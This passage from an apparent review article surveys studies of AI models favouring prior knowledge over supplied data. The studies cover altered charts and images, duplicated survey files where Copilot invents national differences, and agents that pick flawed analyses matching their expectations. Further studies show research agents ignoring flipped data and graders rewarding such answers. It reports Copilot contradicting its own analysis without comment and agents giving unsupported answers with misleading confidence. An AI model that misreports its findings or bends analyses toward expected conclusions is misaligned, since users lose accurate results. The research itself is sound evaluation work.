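On the two harder sets, only about 22% of the errors repeated the old answer. The six open models did worse overall, but most of their errors were also new wrong answers. Models that fail on an altered chart usually respond to the change but misread it.

Some of the repeated answers do seem to come from memory. In a new version of a chart showing the ages at which people do various activities, watching TV was no longer the longest-lasting "time waster", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose it and gave reasons that fitted the original chart better. Jiang and colleagues had another model score how strongly each explanation reused claims about the original chart. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 89 out of 100 when it repeated its old answer and 59 when it gave a new wrong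 one. However, an explanation for the same answer will tend to resemble the earlier one anyway. Jiang and colleagues accept that the comparison can't separate memory from other mistakes.

These charts test a weaker kind of prior than bluffbench does. The new data didn't have to contradict common knowledge, so a model had little prior knowledge to fall back on unless it remembered the chart. The results show how often models misread charts when expectations are mild, and bluffbench shows how much a strong expectation can increase that rate.

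### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test with photographs and drawings. They made small changes to familiar images, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count the legs or stripes. The models identified the unaltered subjects and answered questions about them correctly every time. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the unaltered version.

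| Image | Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | An extra stripe, ring or similar element | 6.1% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chessboards | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | In half of the images, the usual answer made false | 50.9% |

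The illusion questions have only two possible answers, so 50.9% is about chance. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

These models are generally poor at counting, but that doesn't fully explain their errors. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal had four legs, the models were right about only 25% of the altered images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the part of the model that processes images identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was present inside the model but wasn't used in the answer. Altman and Couch reached a similar conclusion about plots.

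Context made the models more likely to give the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and lowered the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. That drop is about twice the gain in accuracy, so many of the familiar answers were replaced by other wrong ones, which shows that the models counted poorly even without the background.

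Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have known them from training. Yet 43% of the time, models gave the count that would have fit the surrounding cells. This means an expectation can come from the image itself, so a wrong answer that fits a pattern isn't always a sign of parametric knowledge.

Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little. On some questions, accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then fell as reasoning got longer still. When o4-mini was given tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of questions and gained about two points. Examples of altered images didn't help either, although the later *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* found that they helped some models. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the test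 isn't trivial for humans.

Image generators also tend to fall back on prior knowledge, which makes such tests difficult to build. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. They had to inspect the images by hand and throw out the failures.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 altered images. (This is a different Sun from the one behind *Task Matters*.) Some images show objects with missing parts or changed logos, and others are brain scans in which the tumour area comes from a different type of scan. Each answer counts as correct, biased (matching what is usually true) or other.

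| Model | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images | Biased, altered images | Other, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |

Six open models gave biased answers to between 54 and 69% of the questions about altered images. These rates probably exaggerate the effect of priors, because the prompts reminded the models of what is usually true before asking the question. Many questions also left little room for unbiased errors. A wrong "yes" or "no" was normally the biased answer, and the multiple-choice questions set the visible answer against the expected one, so a model that guessed would also have given many biased answers. The models also often failed on the original images, unlike those tested by Vo and colleagues.

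Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a closer look helps. They supplied crops and enlargements of the altered area, so the models didn't have to find it. Enlargements raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and crops raised GPT-5's by 4.5. Five of the six open models became less accurate with either aid, and the sixth gained at most half a point. Counting questions hardly benefited, and enlargements cut accuracy on them by an average of 3.1 points across all the models.

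## Identical data under different names

Bluffbench's suggestive and neutral charts differed in both shape and names. To isolate the effect of names, experimenters can keep every number or sentence in a dataset the same and change only what the data are supposed to be about. Any consistent difference in the findings must then come from the names.

An experimenter can test whether names affect what a model reports in two ways. One is to copy one group's answers and label the copies as a second group, so that any difference the model reports between the groups is false. The other is to give separate runs the same file under different names. Each answer may then look reasonable on its own, and the effect of the names only becomes visible when someone compares the runs. This method needs many runs per name, because a model's answers also vary when nothing changes.

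### Copilot and the duplicated survey

In a test of Copilot published in May 2026, Kucharski made two copies of 2,000 simulated answers about emotions and labelled one "UK" and the other "US". He shuffled the rows and asked, "How do US and UK differ in their responses?" Copilot replied that the two countries expressed similar emotional states but differed in tone, intensity and wording.

For a second file, Kucharski had a language model write 200 statements about career aspirations and pasted them in five times, labelled US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again described national differences. When asked to dig deeper, it ran a keyword analysis that correctly gave identical results for all five countries. Copilot didn't remark on this. It then offered a more detailed breakdown that contradicted the keyword analysis, reporting that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want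 a career in the arts and that Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

Frailey expected neutral labels to make these differences disappear, but Copilot still reported differences between "Country 1", "Country 2" and so on. In the careers file, it also gave each numbered country a real flag, and the "structured, professional, policy-oriented" Country 4 got Germany's. Copilot therefore didn't need country names to invent differences, though the names may still influence which ones it invents. The wording of the requests probably contributed, since Kucharski asked how the countries differ and Frailey asked Copilot to look for differences. A commenter on Kucharski's post suggested asking the same questions without any data, which would help show whether the answers depended on the file.

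Other products and settings gave mixed results. A journalist repeated the careers test in The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot*. Copilot's automatic mode and Gemini Flash 3.5 both answered with national stereotypes and added quotations that made them appear to have read the file. ChatGPT's Instant mode and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and found the copies, as did Copilot and Gemini in their thinking modes. But Copilot still reported differences between the countries in the emotions file when Frailey switched it to "think deeper". Claude Opus 4.6 found that this file contained 400 distinct statements, each appearing equally often in both countries.

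These tests show that a widely used product can report differences that don't exist. Kucharski cites a report that about 97% of Copilot usage involves the standard version he tested. But a few conversations can't show how often the error happens. In automatic mode, Copilot chooses the model, so nobody outside Microsoft can say which model answered or how much of the file it read.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. A short program can find exact copies, but real answers from two countries rarely match word for word, and Kucharski points out that counting identical statements doesn't work in that case. A model that catches the copies might still rely on stereotypes when it must judge the meaning of 4,000 different sentences.

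### How large models expect group differences to be

Simulated surveys provide separate evidence of the prior that a model could fall back on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models a person's demographic profile and asked them to predict that person's answers to survey questions. They compared the results with real answers from the US General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. For each question they calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

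$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}, \qquad \Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

$\eta^2$ ranges from 0, where a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer completely. Chen and colleagues call $\Delta\eta^2$ the stereotyping index, and a positive value means that the model exaggerates the importance of the group.

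In the most extreme case, Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The typical exaggeration was much smaller, with a median index between 0.03 and 0.14 for nearly every combination of model and prompt. Even so, it typically made the gap between the most different groups 2.3 times too large in Claude Sonnet 4.6's US answers and 2.5 times too large in its international ones. The models also produced divisions that real people don't have. Real people with different levels of education differed by under 5 percentage points on whether government should provide for everyone, but the difference was 74 points in Sonnet's simulation.

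Some of this exaggeration could come from asking for a single answer. If a model always gives the most likely answer for each profile, two groups that split 45–55 and 55–45 will appear to disagree completely. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models for the probability of each option. Sonnet's index hardly changed on the international questions (0.107 to 0.103) and rose on the US ones. The larger Llama model's index fell from 0.136 to 0.054 on the international questions, so the single-answer format may explain much of the exaggeration for that model.

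Smith (2026) reports the same tendency in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, where simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), human participants also moderately exaggerated real tendencies when they predicted other groups' word associations. But the models' predictions had little connection to the real answers, even after fine-tuning on participants' responses.

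These experiments show that a model that falls back on its prior about groups is likely to overstate the differences between them, even when the groups really do differ. None of the experiments gave the model a dataset to analyse, so they can't show that it would ignore one.

### Names attached to single texts

An analyst can have a model classify each survey answer separately and use a program to count the results, instead of asking the model for an overall impression. The model then doesn't have to aggregate thousands of rows, but the names can still affect each judgement if the model's input includes them.

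Törnberg (2026) measured this in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, using 211 short biographies in which only the first name changed. Nineteen models made about 4 million yes-or-no judgements on 39 questions. Most of the gaps were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the differences were often in the same direction across models. Eighteen of the 19 judged people with names associated with Black Americans to be less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 percentage points. In a file with 2,000 identical answers per group, a gap of that size would easily pass an ordinary significance test.

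The effect doesn't always follow the stereotype. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that training against hiring discrimination may have overcorrected.

An author's stated nationality can change how a model judges the same statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, each presented with different supposed authors. Agreement averaged above 90% when no author was given. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected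 to support the One-China principle. It judged the statement by its expectation about the group, even though the statement contradicted that expectation.

### Framing, prior beliefs and motivated reasoning

Copilot's findings were false because the groups were identical. It is harder to tell whether an agent has made a mistake when separate runs receive the same data under different names. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, each requiring more evidence to establish than the last.

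| Behaviour | What the agent does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Reaches a different conclusion when the description changes | The same data under different names |
| Prior-aligned framing effect | Changes its conclusion in the direction of its prior beliefs | A separate measure of those beliefs |
| Motivated reasoning | Searches for, uses or judges evidence selectively, in favour of the expected conclusion | A record of the steps in the analysis |

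Conclusions that lean toward prior beliefs can be consistent with Bayes' rule, since two analysts with different priors should draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is a fault in the analysis.

Yang tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To measure their priors, he showed them pairs of claims without any data and asked which was more likely. There were three claims per subject, and he varied their order and wording to get 162 comparisons for each agent and subject. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into a strength $\theta$ for each claim:

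$$\Pr(\text{agent picks } j \text{ over } k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

The strengths measure only how likely an agent finds one claim relative to another, not the probability it assigns to either, so we can't use them to work out what a perfect Bayesian with the same prior should have concluded.

Yang then had the agents analyse synthetic data related to these claims.

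| Subject | Claim the agents found unlikely | Neutral version | Claim they found likely | Truth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | COVID-19 vaccination causes throat cancer | Exposure X causes it | Alcohol causes it | The exposure nearly doubles the odds |
| Elections | Manipulation of the 2024 US election | Country X | Venezuela | Manipulation worth 0.9 points, with 0.5 needed for a "yes" |
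| War | China would decisively defeat Taiwan in 2028 | State A and island state B | Turkey and Cyprus | A 58% chance, with 50% needed for a "yes" |

The agents' priors followed this order, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed states last. Each agent could write and run code but could not access the web. Yang made ten versions of each dataset and ran every agent five times on each version under each name, 1,800 runs in total. The correct answer was always "yes", but the data left room for judgement. The war file, for example, combined 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs, whose estimates fell on both sides of the threshold.

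In all three subjects, the agents answered "yes" most often under the name that fitted their priors, least often under the name that contradicted them, and at a rate in between under the neutral name. Larger differences in prior belief tended to go with larger differences in the conclusions. The effect was strongest in medicine, where the rate of "yes" answers was higher for alcohol than for vaccination by 84 percentage points for Claude, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM. The names had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers in medicine and war, and some effect in the election task.

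These differences alone don't prove that the agents did anything wrong. An analyst who forecasts a war over Taiwan should use what they know about Taiwan. Even the medical prompt invited background knowledge by requesting the agent's "best causal interpretation". To find out whether the names also distorted the analysis, Yang looked at how the agents reached their conclusions.

### One mistake with opposite effects

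The medical file had 20,000 patient records. To estimate the effect of an exposure, an analyst has to adjust for differences that existed beforehand, such as age and earlier illness. In these data, it was a mistake to also adjust for follow-up visits and medications recorded after the exposure. The exposure could have caused these, and adjusting for them distorts its estimated effect.

Yang created two versions of the task. In the harmful-effect design, the correct adjustment gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, so the exposure nearly doubles the odds of cancer, and the mistake makes the effect look smaller. In the null-effect design, the exposure has no effect, and the same mistake makes it look harmful. The mistake therefore supports the belief that vaccines are harmless when made in the first design, and the belief that alcohol is harmful when made in the second.

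Suppose an agent believes that vaccine studies have to adjust for follow-up visits, perhaps because vaccinated people see doctors more often. It should then make that adjustment in both designs. If it does so only when the adjustment produces the expected result, the result must be influencing its choice of method. The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed analysis for its final answer.

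| Agent | Harmful effect, alcohol | Harmful effect, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM show the full reversal, choosing the flawed analysis more often for vaccines in the first design and for alcohol in the second. Claude doesn't, but its drop from 66% to 0% for vaccines is also hard to explain by a fixed belief about how to study them. However, GLM also chose the flawed analysis in 40% of the alcohol runs in the first design, where that analysis weakened the result GLM expected, so not every flawed choice was motivated.

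The agents also searched for longer when the correct analysis contradicted their priors. In the harmful-effect design, after first running the correct analysis, Claude issued an average of 1.1 further commands when the exposure was alcohol and 4.5 when it was a vaccine. In the null-effect design, the averages were 1.7 for alcohol and 1.5 for the vaccine, a difference in the predicted direction but too small to mean much.

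Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. One reason for caution is that a Bayesian may also judge a method partly by its result. An epidemiologist who found that a vaccine nearly doubled the odds of throat cancer would be right to suspect the analysis. But the agents had a data dictionary stating that the visits and medications were recorded during follow-up, so they could have ruled out the flawed analysis without seeing its result. And a reader who sees only the final model can't tell that the agent chose it partly because it gave the expected answer.

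Claude's results in the null-effect design look more like ordinary Bayesian weighting. The names changed how Claude interpreted its estimates rather than how it calculated them. It never chose the flawed analysis, and its average odds ratio was nearly the same under every name, but it concluded that the exposure was harmful in 24% of the alcohol runs, 12% of the exposure X runs and none of the vaccine runs.

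GPT-5.6 Sol was much more consistent and often applied a fixed rule in its reasoning, regardless of the results. In the null-effect design, it still wrongly found a harmful effect in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of exposure X runs and 32% of alcohol runs.

### Clearer instructions

Yang also checked whether the names matter less when the prompt leaves an agent fewer decisions. He gave GLM-5.2 two revised versions of the harmful-effect task with the same data. The first added that the goal was to estimate the total causal effect. The second also stated that the follow-up visits and medications came after the exposure.

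| Instructions | "Yes" for vaccine | "Yes" for alcohol | Gap | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Goal stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points | 0.33 |
| Goal and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 0.15 |

The clearer instructions helped considerably, although GLM still gave the wrong answer in more than half of the vaccine runs. The gap in the estimates shrank by almost two-thirds, but the gap in the conclusions by less than two-fifths. The instructions seem to have done more to correct GLM's choice of method than its tendency to reject the result. Yang reports this test only for GLM, the agent with the largest gap, so the findings may not apply equally to the others.

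### The same names with different assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou instead kept the data and the names the same and assigned the agents opposing beliefs. In their immigration experiment, the two groups of agents differed 72% as much as human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Agents also diverged on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

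Their logs show how a belief can influence an analysis before the agent chooses what to report. Two agents fitted a simple model and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and planned to control for them. Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by new arrivals than by the number of immigrants already in a country, and analyses based on new arrivals more often found a positive effect.

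These choices are much harder to fault than adjusting for visits that happened after an exposure. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses. Human reviewers with doctoral training in statistics or a related field checked a sample of 40, and a majority reached the same verdict on 31. Miao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is selective exploration and reporting among defensible analyses, which a reader can't detect from a single report.

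Bertran, Fogliato and Wu found a weaker effect. Agents told to expect a positive result differed only modestly from those told to expect a negative one, compared with the effect of stronger instructions. The number of analyses may explain part of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models and report one, so even a slight preference had many chances to affect the result.

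## Research agents tested on withdrawn and reversed evidence

Yang changed the names in a dataset and kept the values. Zhang and Li instead kept the names and the question but changed the values, so that the evidence for the correct answer disappeared or pointed to a different answer. They tested AI research agents on single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell of a tissue sample. The questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark that turns the conclusions of published studies into multiple-choice questions and supplies each study's data.

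### Three edits to a dataset

Judging whether an agent should have changed its answer requires knowing which answer the edited file supports, so Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic for each question before running the agents. If a question asks which gene marks a certain cell type, the statistic is each candidate gene's average activity in those cells minus its average activity in all other cells. The answer is the gene with the largest difference.

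They then made three edited versions of each dataset.

| Version | Typical edits | What the data now support | What a grounded agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename the donors | The same answer | Keeps its answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete the gene in question, or a group needed for a comparison | No answer | Changes its answer or says that the data can't decide |
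| Flipped | Swap two genes' values, or remove many cells of one type | A different option | Switches to that option |

They recalculated the statistic on every edited file and kept an edit only if it had the intended effect. They also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file, and the data files contained precomputed summaries of the original values. They therefore ran all the final versions, including the unedited one, through the same program to remove such traces.

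The benchmark has 193 questions of this kind, but only 22 of them could be decided with a single statistic. The original data didn't support the official answer to four of those 22, so an agent that analysed the data correctly would have lost marks. Zhang and Li dropped these four, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

### Why a single run can't show grounding

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can establish grounding from one run, which extends the argument from the sleep table to any correct run. Two agents could produce the same commands, results and answer on the original file, even though only one would switch its answer if the evidence were reversed. A grader that sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score.

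The proof applies even to a grader that reads every step, but records of an agent's steps can still reveal bad habits. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and then did not use it. The agent revised a belief after a result refuted it in only 26%.

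These figures come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI, so they may not describe current agents. Leaving a result unused is not always a mistake. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine procedures such as setting up a simulation, where many outputs may need no response. It was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy on one question

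Zhang and Li combine accuracy with the two tests that change the evidence. Let $E$ be the original data, $E_w$ the withdrawn version and $E_f$ the flipped version, and let $a$ be the agent's answer on each. The official answer is $c^*$, and $c'$ is the option that the flipped data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is then

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \ \text{ and }\ \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E)\ \text{ or the agent flags } E_w\big) \ \text{ and }\ a(E_f) = c'\,\big]$$

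To flag the withdrawn data, an agent has to state that the data don't support an answer. The null version is used to check whether editing a file affects the agents by itself, and isn't part of the formula. Editing alone didn't affect them. The Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after a null edit, and also 98% of the time when they ran twice on the same file.

The question about PECAM1, the endothelial gene that an agent named even after its deletion, illustrates the formula. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. For the flipped version, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 the gene most specific to endothelial cells. Six agents answered the question in 16 runs.

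| Agent | Runs | Original | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but flags the data | PAX7 | Follows the data |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Elimination |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recall |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recall |
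| Biomni, running Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recall |

All 16 runs were correct on the original data, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. Only Haiku's three runs met every condition, which makes the evidence-grounded accuracy 3/16, or 19%.

The other runs are consistent with two ways of reaching the right answer, elimination and recall. The three wrong options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out and choose PECAM1 without measuring it. An agent that works by elimination keeps its answer when PECAM1 is missing but changes it when the data are flipped, because another option then fits. An agent that relies on recall keeps its answer in both cases.

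These labels describe the model's answers and can't show what went on inside it. The measure can also undervalue elimination. An agent that checks the three remaining genes in the file and finds that none fits has used the data, but it gets no credit unless it also reports the gap.

The question is also poorly worded, because it asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells. Taken literally, this refers to what the researchers did in the published study, which swapping two genes in a file doesn't change. Some of the runs that kept PECAM1 may therefore have correctly answered the literal question. A fairer test would have asked which gene is most specific to endothelial cells in this file.

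### Accurate agents that don't follow the data

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude Code agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The table shows percentages for each agent. No agent had web access. Each ran three times on every version, except for Biomni, a biomedical research agent, which ran once.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Follows the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
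|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100 | not run | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The high scores without data aren't surprising, since the questions were based on published findings. Accuracy without data was highest on questions about marker genes, at 96%. The prompt without data still included some background on the study, but removing that background lowered the Claude agents' accuracy only from 83% to 78%, so they answered most questions from general knowledge.

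When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the question couldn't be answered from the data. In 84% of those runs, they gave the official answer anyway, which is partly explained by the format forcing them to choose an option.

The flipped data offer a cleaner test because they support one of the options. The Claude agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. The rates varied a lot between questions, and on two of the 18, no Claude run followed the flipped data. Two questions, including one of those, allowed a second defensible analysis, but excluding them raises the average only from 61% to 65%.

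The most accurate agents had some of the lowest evidence-grounded scores, and Haiku, the least accurate, had the highest. Haiku may have scored higher because it knew less, since it also got the fewest questions right without data. But the evidence for a reversed ranking is weak. With only six agents, the negative correlation isn't statistically significant, and the uncertainty ranges for following reversed evidence overlap widely (52 to 91% for Haiku, 30 to 74% for Sonnet). Some of Haiku's lead also came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires agents to say that evidence is missing, they all score between 17 and 28%.

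### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore a flip because it can't analyse the data well enough to notice it. To check this, Zhang and Li replaced every gene symbol in ten questions and their files with a code such as G21386, but kept the same edits to the values. The table shows the results for the Claude agents.

| Measure | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
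| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When codes replaced the familiar names, accuracy without data fell to about the level of guessing, but accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the agents were already able to do the analysis. They also became much more likely to follow the flipped data, which is strong evidence that the names had been interfering. In the experiments on ordinary tables, a drop in accuracy after anonymisation was hard to interpret because the names carried useful information.

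After the change, the models could still answer one question without data, about an eye disease, because they recognised the study from its background description. Without that question, the increase in the share of flips followed is slightly larger, from 54% to 93%. The GPT agents changed in much the same way.

Even when codes replaced the gene names, the agents still chose the gene whose data had been withdrawn. They checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and picked the missing one, often explaining this openly. Those answers can't have come from knowledge of the genes, so part of the credit after withdrawal comes from the multiple-choice format and has little to do with prior knowledge.

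Agents followed the reversed data in 62% of runs where they had also answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. Being able to give the official answer without data therefore didn't make an agent less likely to follow the data on a given question. This doesn't fit the simplest account, in which agents ignore the file when they can already answer from prior knowledge. Zhang and Li give more weight to the anonymisation test. That is reasonable because the test changes the names on the same question, while this comparison is between questions that may differ in many ways.

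The tests also included four synthetic genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro, where the models had little relevant prior knowledge. When an edit reversed the true effect, the Claude agents' answers changed to match in only 53% of cases. But their answers also agreed only 47% of the time when they ran twice on identical data, so random variation in the analysis could explain the failures without any influence from prior knowledge.

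### Should a scientist believe the flipped data?

Rhodopsin is a light-sensitive protein found in the rod cells of the eye, but in one flipped dataset its gene was most active in cones. Sonnet concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology". Many biologists would have done the same, since a labelling error is far more likely than a discovery that overturns basic facts about the eye. By this reasoning, an agent that ignores a flip is using its prior correctly.

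The anonymisation test can't resolve this objection. An agent that sees only codes can't tell that the data contradict established biology, so it would follow the flip whether bias or sensible caution had held it back before. Two other checks by Zhang and Li are more relevant. First, most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict, although an agent that suspects an error in the file should report it, as Sonnet did. Second, some of the flips were biologically ordinary, such as a change in which cell type was most common in a sample. Agents followed these only slightly more often, in 67% of runs compared with 61% overall. If caution about impossible biology were the main reason agents kept the official answer, the difference should have been much larger.

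The agents' reports make the second check less decisive than it seems. Each agent also had to rate how well the data supported its answer. Agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the official answer after a flip, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the flip. Agents that kept the official answer therefore usually indicated that something was wrong, even when they didn't say what.

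Some of the selective doubt also can't be justified as caution. After another flip, Opus found that matrix fibroblasts barely expressed the gene HES1, but chose it anyway "by ruling those out, not because the data show it". An agent that questions only the measurements that contradict its expectations will tend to confirm them, like the agents that searched for longer when a result about vaccines surprised them. Some of the 30% were probably defensible scientific judgements, but the agents rarely gave the user enough information to tell which.

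### Graders that reward the wrong answer

A grader can have the same weakness as an agent. Zhang and Li tested the benchmark's own scoring and two language models that read a shortened record of each analysis. All three had the official answer but no warning that the data might have changed.

The flip AUC measures how a grader responds to a flip. It is the probability that a run that followed the flipped data gets a higher score than one that didn't, with ties counting as half. The flip AUC would be close to 1 for a good grader and 0.5 for a grader that assigned scores at random.

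| Grader | Flip AUC, standard prompt | Flip AUC, asked to grade grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's official score | 0.11 | not applicable |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The official score's result is almost inevitable, because the score compares answers with a key that is wrong for the flipped file. The results for the language-model graders are more worrying, because they could see the agents' calculations, including statements that evidence was missing, and still preferred the runs that ignored the data. For one withdrawn dataset, on tooth decay, three different agents noted that the file contained no samples from deep cavities and then named the gene VCAM1 because of its known function. The Opus grader gave each of them 7 out of 10.

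Zhang and Li tried three repairs, and each fixed a different problem.

The first was an extra answer option stating that the data are insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs. This cut the credit for the official answer in withdrawn runs from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had named a deleted gene's cell type from memory, but chose the new option when it was available. The option had little effect on flipped data, where the credit fell only from 30% to 21%. This was expected because flipped data are sufficient to decide the question.

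The second repair was to instruct the grading models to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if it matched the official answer. This reversed their preference on flipped data (see the table) and lowered the three VCAM1 scores from 7 to 3, but it was only partly effective on withdrawn data in general.

The third addresses the opposite error, in which a grader gives no credit to an agent that followed the data. In a GeneBench-Pro problem about how strongly parts of a chromosome connect, the true difference between two groups was 2.40. Opus estimated 1.87, and after Zhang and Li swapped the groups, it estimated −1.87. Both answers were outside the permitted margin and scored zero, the same as if Opus had ignored the swap. Comparing the second answer with the first answer's negative, instead of the official value, gives credit for responding to the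 data. This method only works when we know exactly how an edit changes the correct answer.

These results come from a small set of hand-built tests: 18 questions for the main results, ten with hidden gene names, and four synthetic problems. The questions had to be simple enough for one statistic to decide, which may have made them easier than most to answer from general knowledge. The 41% is therefore best read as a result for familiar biology in a multiple-choice format, not as an estimate of how often research agents ignore data in general.

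### Altered laws of nature

Experimenters can test the same thing without multiple-choice options by simulating a world in which a familiar physical law is slightly different, letting a model take measurements, and asking it for the formula. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated worlds, one with the real law and one with an altered version. (This is a different Zhao from the one who ran the peptide experiment.) For instance, a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass of the bob under the real law, but it depends on both in the altered world.

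The benchmark has 20 historical laws, such as Ohm's and Kepler's, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each model worked under three protocols:

- **Prior-only:** the model receives no observations and has to answer from the task description and what it already knows.
- **Fixed:** the model receives observations that the researchers chose, four in the main results.
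- **Adaptive:** the model chooses its own experiments and decides when to stop.

A submitted formula achieves weak success if it predicts every hidden test case within a set tolerance, and strict success if it also matches the true formula exactly.

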